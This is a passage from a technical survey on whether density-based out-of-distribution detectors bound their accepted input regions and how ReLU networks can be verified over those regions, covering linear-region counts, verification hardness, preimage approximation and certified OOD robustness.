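The function F maps each half of the interval from −1 to 1 onto the whole interval. Suppose that the detector applies F twice and accepts results between −0.1 and 0.1. The second application gives such a result only if its input is between 0.45 and 0.55 or between −0.55 and −0.45. Tracing these two intervals back through the first application gives four accepted intervals, each 0.05 wide, centred on −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75.

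After k folds, one accepted interval of features corresponds to 2ᵏ separate intervals of inputs. Each is 0.2/2ᵏ wide, so their total length remains 0.2. Inputs beyond −1 and 1 never pass, because F moves them further out. Ten folds take 20 ReLU units and give 1,024 intervals, and 20 folds take 40 units and give over a million. If the normal inputs came from only one of the 1,024 intervals, the detector could not distinguish them from inputs in the other 1,023. An invertible flow never maps two inputs to the same point, which makes its level sets easier to describe.

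Montúfar and colleagues point out that such networks do not require perfectly tuned weights, because a small enough change to the weights never reduces the number of linear regions. They also looked for folding in a trained network by taking two training examples that produced similar activations in one hidden unit and altering one example until the activations were equal. This is weak evidence that a detector would confuse the two, because a single unit outputs one number and very different inputs can easily share it. Two inputs are guaranteed to get the same value from every density over 512 features only if they agree on all 512.

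### How many linear regions can a network have?

For a network with one hidden layer, geometry gives the maximum exactly. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) treats each unit's boundary as a hyperplane and counts the regions into which the hyperplanes divide the input space. With two inputs, the boundaries are lines. A new line crosses each of m existing lines at most once, so the crossings divide it into at most m + 1 stretches, and each stretch splits one region in two. Starting from one region and no lines, this gives at most

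1 + m + m(m − 1)/2

regions for m lines. Three lines make at most 7 regions, although three units have 2³ = 8 possible patterns.

Zaslavsky's theorem extends the count to n inputs, where m units make at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

regions. Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. For 100 neurons and 10 inputs, the sum is about 1.9 × 10^13. That is a huge number, but 100 units have 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible patterns, so nearly all the patterns never occur. If there are at least as many inputs as units, every pattern can occur.

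In a deeper network, each layer can subdivide the regions that the previous layer created. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the dimension of a region's activations to bound how many parts the next layer can split it into. If only three units are on in a region, its activations vary in at most three directions. A next layer of 100 units can then split the region into at most 166,751 parts, however many inputs the network has.

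### Trained networks have far fewer

The maximum number of regions over all possible weights may be a poor guide to the number in a trained network. The 2023 survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* treats the expected number of regions, which Hanin and Rolnick studied, as a separate line of research.

Their argument is easiest to follow for a network with one input. A unit switches on or off wherever its weighted sum z(x) crosses a level b, which its constant determines. Suppose that, given the weights, b is random with a probability density of at most C_bias, and that the slope of z has an average size of at most C_grad. The expected number of crossings in an interval of length ℓ is then at most C_grad · C_bias · ℓ. With N units the expected number of switches is at most N times this, no matter how many layers the units form. For n inputs, with N at least n, Hanin and Rolnick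 prove that the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume in a large enough cube is at most

(TN)ⁿ / n!,

where the constant T depends on C_grad and C_bias.

The folding example violates the assumption about slopes, because after ten folds the output has a slope of 1,024 or −1,024 almost everywhere between −1 and 1. A unit can switch many times only if its weighted sum swings widely like this, or if many weights and constants are precisely coordinated. Hanin and Rolnick argue that neither is likely at initialisation and that both appear difficult to learn by gradient descent.

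They tested this by training small networks on MNIST digits and counting the activation regions in planes through the origin and two random training images. The count started near N²/2, where N is the total number of units, which gives 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. It fell slightly during training and then recovered, but it never grew exponentially. The same three layers could produce more than 2 million regions in a plane by folding it, since two layers can fold the plane into 10,000 squares and the third can split each square into 211 parts. Networks trained on corrupted or random data, which should reward extra regions, also ended with about as many regions as they started with.

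This evidence suggests that regions like the million intervals above are unlikely in an ordinary trained network, but it doesn't show that A is simple. The theorem assumes bounded constants, and Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that nothing guarantees they stay bounded during training. The counts also cover only planes through the input space. Over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, a network with 60 units can have 2^60 regions, which the theorem doesn't rule out. For N = 10,000 units and the n = 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the expression Nⁿ/n! is about 10^2907.

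A network can also be designed to have more regions. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) replaces single units with blocks five layers deep. If the layer is wide enough, this gives about 32^D times as many regions as an ordinary layer with D inputs. Hanin and Rolnick's experiments cover only ordinary networks.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that exactly counting the linear regions of a ReLU network is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer, and that with two or more layers even approximating the count is hard. For one layer with hyperplanes in general position, Zaslavsky's formula gives the count, so the hard one-layer cases involve special arrangements, such as those with parallel hyperplanes.

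### Why exact answers can take exponential time

A verification program checks whether any accepted input violates the property P, which doesn't require counting the regions. It can do this exactly if the network, the detector's test and P are all piecewise linear, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan note in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). For each activation pattern, it only has to check linear inequalities, which is fast, but a network with N units has up to 2^N patterns.

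Every known method takes exponential time in some cases. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and others that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a program can check a proposed violation quickly, and that a fast method for finding violations in every network would also solve thousands of other problems with no known fast solution.

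One of these problems is satisfiability. Given m conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", it asks whether some assignment of true and false meets them all. A small ReLU network can encode this question. Let the accepted region be the cube where every xᵢ is between 0 and 1, with 1 standing for true. For each condition, write a, b and c for its three terms, using 1 − xᵢ for "not xᵢ", and compute

min(1, a + b + c) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

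For each variable, compute

min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) = xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1),

which is zero only if xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. The output g(x) is the sum of the first kind of term minus the sum of the second. It never exceeds m, and it equals m only at an assignment of zeros and ones that meets every condition. The property "g(x) is below m" therefore holds throughout the accepted region exactly when no such assignment exists.

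This network has one hidden layer and its accepted region is a cube, so the difficulty remains even when the detector's accepted region is simple. The NP-completeness result covers accepted regions defined by linear inequalities, such as a limit on each feature. An ellipsoid adds a quadratic inequality, but the problem for each pattern is still convex, and the number of patterns remains the main obstacle.

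Computing the exact volume of the accepted inputs that violate P is harder still, since it would also settle whether any exist, apart from violations confined to a set of zero volume. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) notes that computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a satisfiability problem. An explicit description can also be too long to write down. Any list of convex pieces that describes the folded region needs at least 2ᵏ entries, because no convex piece can span a gap.

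### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes verification as NP-hard in general but reports that the size of problem verification programs can handle is growing rapidly.

Kotha and colleagues give an example with a version of the object detector YOLO that has 167,000 neurons. A standard program proved 348 of 464 robustness queries in under four seconds each. It proved 48 of the remaining 116 within a limit of five minutes, and an improved version proved six more. But these queries concern variations on individual images. A claim about all of A covers a much larger set, on which many more units can switch, so the same program may fail to prove it.

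A volume that is hard to compute exactly can still be estimated well. In the folding example, A fills 10% of the interval from −1 to 1 however many pieces it has, and 10,000 random points would usually estimate this share to within 0.6 percentage points. Random points are much less useful if A occupies a tiny share of the box, because they would all miss it.

Proving that P holds on all of A doesn't require listing its pieces either. If P holds on the whole interval from −1 to 1, one proof on that interval covers all 1,024 accepted intervals. In this method, called over-approximation, a program proves P on a simpler set that contains A. The proof fails if P doesn't hold somewhere in the larger set outside A, even if it holds on all of A.

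### Drawing the region in two dimensions

Kotha and colleagues developed INVPROP, a program that computes such outer sets, and tried it on a small OOD detector. The detector is a classifier with two inputs and two hidden layers of 200 units. Its outputs are y₀ and y₁ for the two normal classes and y₂ for OOD inputs, and it accepts an input if max(y₀, y₁) exceeds y₂. Its accepted region is a preimage, like that of a density computed through a network, although the detector does not estimate a density. The training data consisted of two separate clusters of normal points, plus OOD points scattered over the rest of a square.

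INVPROP encloses the region with straight lines. For a direction c, it computes a number β such that c · x ≥ β for every accepted x, so the whole region lies on one side of the line c · x = β. Kotha and colleagues used 40 evenly spaced directions, and the resulting lines formed a polygon around the region.

Finding the best β exactly is as hard as verification, so INVPROP relaxes each ReLU whose sign is uncertain. If a unit's weighted sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output lies on or below the line

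u(z − l)/(u − l).

For l = −1 and u = 3, the line has height 0.75 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. Tighter limits on z reduce this error. Earlier programs calculated the limits only from the allowed inputs, whereas INVPROP also uses the condition that the detector accepts the input. In one of Kotha and colleagues' examples, a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) for x between −2 and 2, and the accepted outputs are those from 1 to 1.02. The output is below 1 when x is negative and equals 2x + 1 otherwise, so the acceptance condition narrows the limits on x from −2 and 2 to 0 and 0.01.

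The table compares the outer sets for the OOD detector. The ratio is the outer set's area divided by the accepted region's area, which Kotha and colleagues estimated from a million random points.

| Method | Ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best cuts, one polygon | 1.47 | 1,562 seconds |
| INVPROP, one polygon | 4.39 | 4 seconds |
| INVPROP, one polygon per quadrant | 1.14 | 12 seconds |

Even with exact cuts, the polygon is 47% too large. The accepted region isn't convex, so any convex set that contains it also includes some rejected inputs. Splitting the square into four quadrants and drawing a polygon in each works much better, because the union of the polygons doesn't have to be convex.

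This approach becomes harder in higher dimensions. Forty cuts can closely enclose a shape in a plane, but in d dimensions even a box takes 2d cuts, which is 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. A box also fits round shapes poorly, and the fit worsens with dimension. The smallest box around a disc has 1.27 times the disc's area, while in ten dimensions the smallest box around a ball has about 400 times the ball's volume. Kotha and colleagues acknowledge that INVPROP would have difficulty with shapes such as spheres in high dimensions and that splitting the input space might not scale.

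### Inner and outer bounds on larger networks

An outer set shows which inputs the detector certainly rejects, but it doesn't prove that the detector accepts any particular input. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, therefore compute an inner set as well. Write g(x) for the amount by which an input passes the detector's test, so that the detector accepts x if g(x) ≥ 0. On any part of the input box, relaxing the ReLUs gives two linear functions with

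L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ U(x).

Inputs with L(x) ≥ 0 certainly pass, and inputs with U(x) < 0 certainly fail. The program PREMAP2 improves these bounds by splitting the box according to whether a chosen ReLU unit is on or off. In each part, that unit is exactly linear, so its relaxation error disappears. The program can stop at any time with valid bounds, but it estimates the volume they cover by random sampling.

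On the same OOD detector and without a graphics processor, PREMAP2 took 6.9 seconds to find an inner set that covers 90% of the accepted region and 2.9 seconds to find an outer set 10% larger than the region. Only the inputs between the two sets remain undecided. For verification, proving P on the outer set proves it for every accepted input, and any violation found in the inner set is a violation on an accepted input.

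Björklund and colleagues also applied PREMAP2 to image classifiers, where the preimage is the set of inputs that keep the correct label. They let the pixels in a small patch of a 32 by 32 image take any value and kept the rest of the image fixed. The patches ranged from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, or 27 to 108 colour values. For traffic signs, the table gives the share of cases in which PREMAP2 and the original PREMAP reached their targets within ten minutes. The targets were an inner set with at least 90% of the preimage's volume and an outer set with at most 110%.

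| Network | Inner set, PREMAP | Inner set, PREMAP2 | Outer set, PREMAP | Outer set, PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 50% | 85% | 86% | 94% |
| Convolutional | 36% | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The high figures for outer sets are partly due to easy cases. Most changes to a small patch don't alter the label, so the preimage often fills nearly all of the box of allowed inputs, and the box itself is already a good enough outer set. Convolutional networks take longer because they have more ReLU units, with 28,800 in the first layer alone. Approximating a detector's accepted region is a much larger problem, since all 3,072 input values can vary at once.

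The approximation can fall short even when the network has few inputs. On one low-dimensional control task, the inner set covered only 47% of the preimage after ten minutes, against a target of 75%. In *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, Hess and Feuerriegel (2026) ran PREMAP2 on an ordinary two-input network that had learned a function with several separate valleys. With up to 1,024 subdivisions, it covered 80% of the preimage in about two minutes. Doubling the number of subdivisions nearly doubled the time without further improvement. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) also treats exact preimages as infeasible in general and uses approximate ones.

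### A network whose preimages are ellipsoids

Hess and Feuerriegel avoid the problem by changing the network. Their model, TRIO, computes

F(x) = min over r of [β_r + φ_r(d_r(x))],

where each d_r(x) is a Mahalanobis-style distance from x to a learned centre, β_r is a constant and φ_r is an increasing function with φ_r(0) = 0, which can itself be a neural network. The minimum is at most g if at least one of its terms is. For a given r with β_r ≤ g, this happens when

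d_r(x) ≤ φ_r⁻¹(g − β_r),

which describes an ellipsoid in input space. For example, if β_r = 1 and φ_r(d) = d², the radius at g = 5 is 2. The preimage is therefore a union of at most as many ellipsoids as the model has components, and a program only has to calculate one radius for each. If F were a detector's abnormality score, its accepted region would be bounded and explicit.

On the function with several valleys, TRIO computed its preimage in 0.01 seconds. This preimage is exact for the function TRIO learned, and its overlap with the true preimage (the area of their intersection divided by the area of their union) was 0.96.

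TRIO can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs, but it may need many components. For functions with bounded slope, Hess and Feuerriegel prove that the error with Q components is at most a constant times Q^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. At this rate, halving the error takes four times as many components with two inputs, about 1,000 times as many with ten, and about 10^925 times as many with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

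## Can the accepted region be kept close to the data?

TRIO's ellipsoids are bounded by construction, but most classifiers are ordinary ReLU networks. The simplest detector for such a network accepts an input if the network's confidence, its largest softmax probability, is high enough. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this detector accepts inputs arbitrarily far from the data in almost every direction.

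### Confidence along a ray

Take any input x other than the origin and multiply it by a growing factor α. The points αx form a ray. A ReLU network has finitely many activation regions, and because they are convex, each meets the ray in a single stretch. Beyond some α, the ray therefore stays in one region forever. From there on, the output for class k is

f_k(αx) = α·s_k + a_k,

where the slope s_k and the constant a_k no longer change. If class k has the largest slope, its probability is

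1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(s_k − s_j) + a_j − a_k)), summed over the other classes j.

Every exponent goes to minus infinity as α grows, so the probability tends to 1. For two classes with slopes of 1 and 0 and equal constants, the confidence is already 99.995% at α = 10.

The argument needs one slope to be strictly the largest. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have the same linear part in any region, so ties occur only in a negligible set of directions. They consider this assumption very weak, because it is hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. Dividing all outputs by a fixed temperature before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, only changes how fast the probability approaches 1.

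A detector that uses a density over features can reject inputs far along the same ray. The features eventually have the form αu + b for a fixed vector u, so if u is not zero, their Mahalanobis distance from every class grows without limit and the detector rejects the input. The accepted region can still be unbounded, as in the two-unit example, where the detector accepts an endless strip because the features stop changing along it. Scaling features to length 1, as the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues does, means that rejection is no longer guaranteed even when u is not zero. The scaled features converge to u/‖u‖, and if that point is close enough to the training features, the detector accepts every input far enough along the ray.

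Images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the median factor was 8.1, which takes most pixels out of range. After they moved the values back into the allowed range, confidence still exceeded 95% for 99.9% of the images. They also trained networks to produce low confidence throughout a neighbourhood of noise images. On CIFAR-10 this raised the median factor to 45.3 and cut the share of images above 95% confidence to 3.4%, but on SVHN the share was still 50.2%.

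Radial basis function networks, an older design, do not have this problem. Their outputs are weighted sums of bumps exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²) centred on the training points x_i. Far from all the training points, every bump shrinks towards zero, so the outputs, and therefore the class probabilities, become nearly equal. Suppose γ = 1, there are ten classes, and the weights of any two classes differ by at most 100 in total. Then, by the theorem of Hein and colleagues, every class probability is between 9% and 11% at any input more than 2.64 from every training point.

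### A density that limits the confidence

A ReLU classifier can get the same behaviour from a density that falls with distance. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, fit one Gaussian mixture p_in to normal inputs and another, p_out, to a large collection of miscellaneous photographs. Each has 100 components, and distances take the covariance of the normal data into account. For M classes, the combined model reports

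p(y | x) = [p_c(y | x) · p_in(x) + (λ/M) · p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)],

where p_c is the classifier's own probability and λ is the assumed ratio of OOD to normal inputs, which they set to 1. The second term treats all classes as equally likely for an OOD input. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy depends only on the classifier.

Since p_c is never more than 1, the ratio b = p_in(x)/p_out(x) limits the confidence. With λ = 1, the limit is

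(1 + Mb) / (M(1 + b)).

For ten classes, a confidence of 90% requires b to be at least 8, so a detector with that threshold accepts only inputs whose normal density is at least eight times their OOD density, whatever the classifier computes.

Meinke and Hein make every component of p_out wider than every component of p_in, so b goes to zero in every direction. In the earlier 3,072-dimensional example, with a background Gaussian twice as wide as the normal one, 90% confidence is possible only within a distance of 75.3 from the origin. This region is bounded, but it is a full ball, so it includes the space inside the shell where the normal data lie.

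The mixtures also give a bound over a ball of radius R. The program subtracts R from the distance between the ball's centre and each component of p_in, stopping at zero, and adds R to the distance for each component of p_out. It then calculates b from these new distances. Suppose that p_in and p_out are one-dimensional Gaussians with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2. For a ball of radius 1 around a point 5 away from that centre, the program uses a distance of 4 for p_in and 6 for p_out, which limits the confidence to 15% for ten classes. The true limit within the ball is lower, at 10.4%, because no single point is at both distances.

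Meinke and Hein applied the bound to 200 images of uniform noise for each dataset. Around each image, they computed the largest ball in which the confidence provably stays below 1.1 times its minimum possible value, or 11% for ten classes. The balls were large, though none contained a training or test image. They also tested an ordinary classifier and a Mahalanobis detector on the last layer's features. For each detector, every one of the 200 balls for CIFAR-10 contained an input that it scored as more normal than the median test image. Both detectors had an AUROC of 0 on these worst inputs.

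Meinke and Hein's own model had a measured AUROC of 1.000 and a certified AUROC, the lowest that the proof allows, of 0.947. The two differ because 5.3% of the normal test images also had a confidence below 11%. The model's classification error was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network, but on CIFAR-100 the error rose from 23.3% to 25.9%.

Uniform noise is an easy case because it is far from any photograph. Near real images, a mixture of 100 Gaussians over pixels is too crude to distinguish normal from out-of-distribution inputs, and the bound is uninformative.

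### Bounding the score around OOD images

For OOD images that resemble the normal ones, the proof has to deal with the network itself. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) calculates an upper bound on the network's confidence over all images made by changing each pixel of an OOD image by up to ε. It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each value passing through the network with a lower and an upper limit. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 lies between 0.8 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.9 and 1.2 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.9. Applying a ReLU to both limits gives the limits on the next layer's input, and the calculation repeats.

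The limits are always valid but can be loose, because the method ignores how units depend on each other. If two units both compute ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the intervals only place it between −1 and 1. Such errors build up with depth. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore use fairly shallow networks and train them to make the bound itself small on miscellaneous photographs. For CIFAR-10 they apply the bound only to the 80% of photographs where it is easiest to satisfy, because some of the others show the same kinds of object as the normal data. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the resulting network's confidence is provably below 22.7% (complete uncertainty would be 10%) throughout the ball of radius 0.01.

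To summarise such results, the researchers replace each OOD image with the most confidently classified image in its ball and compute the AUROC. Nobody can calculate this worst-case AUROC exactly, but a search for high-confidence images gives an upper limit (the measured value below), and the intervals give a lower limit (the certified value). Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Normal / OOD data | Radius ε | Network | Accuracy | AUROC, unchanged images | Worst case, measured | Worst case, certified |
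|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.980 | 0.342 | None |
| | | Interval-trained | 98.7% | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | Ordinary | 95.5% | 0.952 | 0.111 | None |
| | | Interval-trained | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | Ordinary | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | None |
| | | Interval-trained | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |

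The SVHN result is close to perfect, even though training used neither CIFAR collection. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, however, even the measured worst case is below chance. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, which is true relative to an ordinary network of the same design. But that design limits accuracy to about 90% on CIFAR-10, while a standard ResNet-18 reaches 95%.

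Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this cost by using two networks. A small discriminator, trained with interval bounds, estimates the probability p(in | x) that an input is normal, and an unrestricted classifier assigns the label. With K classes, the reported probability is

p(y | x) = p_c(y | x) · p(in | x) + (1/K)(1 − p(in | x)),

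which is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · p(in | x). A proof about the discriminator therefore covers the combination. If p(in | x) is at most 0.2 throughout a ball and there are ten classes, the confidence there is at most 28%. All the results below are for ε = 0.01. Restricted ImageNet consists of photographs of nine types of animal.

| Normal / OOD data | Model | Accuracy | AUROC, unchanged images | Worst case, measured | Worst case, certified |
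|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | None |
| | Single interval-trained network | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| | Two networks | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | Ordinary | 77.4% | 0.819 | 0.002 | None |
| | Two networks | 77.2% | 0.915 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
| Restricted ImageNet / flowers | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.923 | 0.005 | None |
| | Two networks | 97.3% | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |

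The two-network model keeps its accuracy, but its certified values are low. A better proof technique would hardly raise them, because they almost equal the measured values. A certified AUROC of 0.533 means only that a normal image outscores the worst version of a house number slightly more than half the time. When Meinke and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images, neither their method nor any other they knew of could usefully bound the share of OOD images that pass in the worst case.

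These proofs also cover only the balls around chosen OOD images. A ball of radius 0.01 takes up at most 0.02^3072, or about 10^−5219, of the space of possible CIFAR-10 images, so even millions of certified balls would leave almost all of the accepted region unexamined.

Meinke and colleagues control what happens farther away by forcing the discriminator's last layer to have negative weights. Its output is then a constant minus a positive combination of ReLU features, so it falls without limit along any ray on which some feature keeps growing, and the combined confidence tends to 1/K. They report that at least one feature kept growing in all the cases they checked. The accepted region is bounded only if this holds in every direction. If the only features were ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁), almost every direction would satisfy the condition, yet the discriminator would accept an endless strip around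 the line x₁ = 0.

Small changes to an input remain a serious weakness of current detectors. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, score several noisy copies of each input and use the median m and the typical deviation from it, d. Their score is

min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + c/d),

where t is the value of m that 95% of held-out normal images exceed and c is a constant. The last factor rewards inputs whose score is stable under noise. Under deliberate small changes, they measured AUROC values up to 0.40 higher than those of earlier detectors.

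This evidence is experimental, and part of the gain doesn't apply to a detector that accepts 95% of normal images. At the threshold t that gives this acceptance rate, the combined score is at least t exactly when the median m is, so Stoica and colleagues' detector accepts the same inputs as the median alone. With one common base score and CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the median alone accepted 62% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images.

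Some recent guarantees described as certified do not limit how far an accepted input can be from the training data. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, gives a guarantee about error rates over time. It studies detectors that keep updating themselves on the inputs they receive in use, so that early mistakes can distort later decisions. It proves that limiting the rate of false discoveries in each batch does not prevent this distortion in the long run, and that cutting the feedback loop does.

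### Features that preserve distances

The third remedy changes the feature map. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse, in which the network maps OOD inputs to the same part of feature space as normal ones. No density over the features can then separate them. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) concludes that test accuracy alone cannot detect feature collapse, after comparing two small networks that perform equally well on a two-dimensional task even though the features of one have collapsed.

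The usual countermeasure is a two-sided limit on how much the feature map h changes distances. *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) imposes such a limit on each layer. For the whole map it has the form

ℓ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

The constant ℓ is what keeps the accepted region small. Suppose that a detector accepts inputs whose features lie within r of a class mean. If it accepts x and x′ for the same class, then both feature vectors are within r of the mean and at most 2r apart. The left-hand inequality gives

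‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2r/ℓ.

If one of these inputs is a training example, every other accepted input of that class is within 2r/ℓ of it. For a Mahalanobis detector, r is the cut-off distance times the largest standard deviation of the features in any direction. The bound is tighter for a detector that accepts only inputs whose features are within r of some training example's features, because every accepted input is then within r/ℓ of a training example. In the endless-strip example, (1, 0) and (1, −1,000,000) have the same features, so ℓ must be 0 and there is no bound.

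Networks with residual connections offer a way to guarantee a positive ℓ. A residual block computes x + g(x), adding its input to the output of a few ordinary layers. If g increases distances by at most a factor q < 1, the triangle inequality gives

‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − q) · ‖x − x′‖.

Spectral normalisation keeps q small by dividing each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) combines it with residual connections. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, a plain feature extractor led to high certainty even far from the data, while one with spectral normalisation and residual connections gave nearly ideal uncertainty. The paper adds that batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations, can break the limit unless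 the developer restricts it too.

Depth weakens the guarantee because the factors multiply. With ten blocks and q = 0.1, ℓ is at least 0.35, so accepted inputs of one class are at most 5.7r apart. With q = 0.5, ℓ may be as low as 0.001, and the bound rises to 2,048r. For r = 1, this larger bound is useless because no two CIFAR-10 images can be more than 55.4 apart.

Other methods encourage the property without guaranteeing it. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) lists a gradient penalty as the main alternative to spectral normalisation. The penalty is a term in the training objective, so it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the training set. Another method trains the network so that the input can be reconstructed from its features. In the experiments of *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), some features collapsed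 completely despite the reconstruction term. The two-sided constraint reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections.

*Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* and *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) both argue that these constraints can backfire, because a small upper constant L makes collapse worse. They cite a theorem that if the inputs are Gaussian, a function with a small L has outputs concentrated around their mean. But this concentration is harmful only when it reduces ℓ relative to r. Halving every feature also halves L, for example, but the accepted region stays the same if the developer halves r too.

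More fundamentally, the guarantee is only as meaningful as the distance measure it uses. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that this measure can be hard to choose for high-dimensional data. For example, pixel values in CIFAR-10 photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two unrelated photographs are about 0.25 · √(2 · 3072) = 19.6 apart. Adding noise of the same standard deviation to a photograph moves it by at most about 13.9. The noisy photograph is therefore closer to the original than an unrelated photograph is, and a region large enough to contain the two unrelated photographs may also contain the noisy one.

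### Why a narrow layer must merge inputs

No choice of weights gives a positive ℓ over all images if the layer has fewer units than the image has values. The case of two input values and one feature shows why. When two opposite points on a circle each move half a turn around it, they swap places, so the difference between their features changes sign. If the feature is continuous, that difference must be zero somewhere along the way, so two opposite points have the same feature.

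The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this to any number of dimensions. Any continuous map from the surface of a ball in m + 1 dimensions to m numbers gives some pair of opposite points the same value. For a layer with 512 features, the ball can be one of radius 0.5 around the uniform mid-grey image, in a 513-dimensional slice through the space of images. Some two opposite images on its surface, at distance 1 from each other, then have identical features, and this holds for any continuous activation function.

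One such pair may matter little, but ReLU networks give the same features to far more inputs than the theorem requires, because within each activation region an input can move in some directions without changing its features. A distance-preserving map could still exist on a smaller set, for example if all photographs lay near a surface with fewer than 512 dimensions. Such a map wouldn't bound the accepted region, because the inequality would also have to hold for accepted inputs off the surface.

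A detector can avoid forced merging by measuring density at a layer at least as wide as the input, although width alone does not guarantee a positive ℓ. If the layer must be narrow, the detector can also test the raw input values, for example with the Gaussian mixtures of Meinke and Hein. It then accepts only inputs that pass both tests, so the accepted region is bounded and the endless strip stops where the raw density becomes too low. Two inputs with identical features that both pass the raw test are still accepted or rejected together.

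## How can a network be verified on every input that a density model accepts?

Even if the accepted region A is bounded, a verification program can prove something about it only if the developer can describe A in a form the program can process. Most proofs use simpler input sets, which are either much larger or much smaller than A.

The largest set a network can be verified on is the set of all possible inputs. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) trained a small classifier on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels and tried to verify that it is always confident when it labels an image as a 7 or an 8. The verifier found counterexamples, but they looked like random noise and revealed almost nothing about how the classifier handles digits. As long as the property fails on noise, no verifier can prove it over all inputs, however well the classifier works on real digits.

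Verifying the network only in small balls around test images avoids the noise, but even millions of balls would cover almost none of the accepted region, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of balls.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that a specification should cover only the inputs that the network will encounter in operation, which they call the data manifold. For some systems, engineers can define this set explicitly. One standard test problem is a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and each property applies to a stated range of each input. For images there is usually no exact definition, so researchers use small regions around the training examples instead. Cordeiro and colleagues say that inputs off the manifold should never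 occur in normal operation, but nothing prevents such inputs from reaching the network. A density detector replaces the undefined manifold with the exactly defined set A and blocks every input outside it.

### Proofs over a generator's inputs

A generator is a network G that turns a short vector z of random numbers into an image. Feeding its output into a classifier f gives a single network f(G(z)). If the output of this network has some property for every z in a set, then the output of f has that property for every image G produces from that set.

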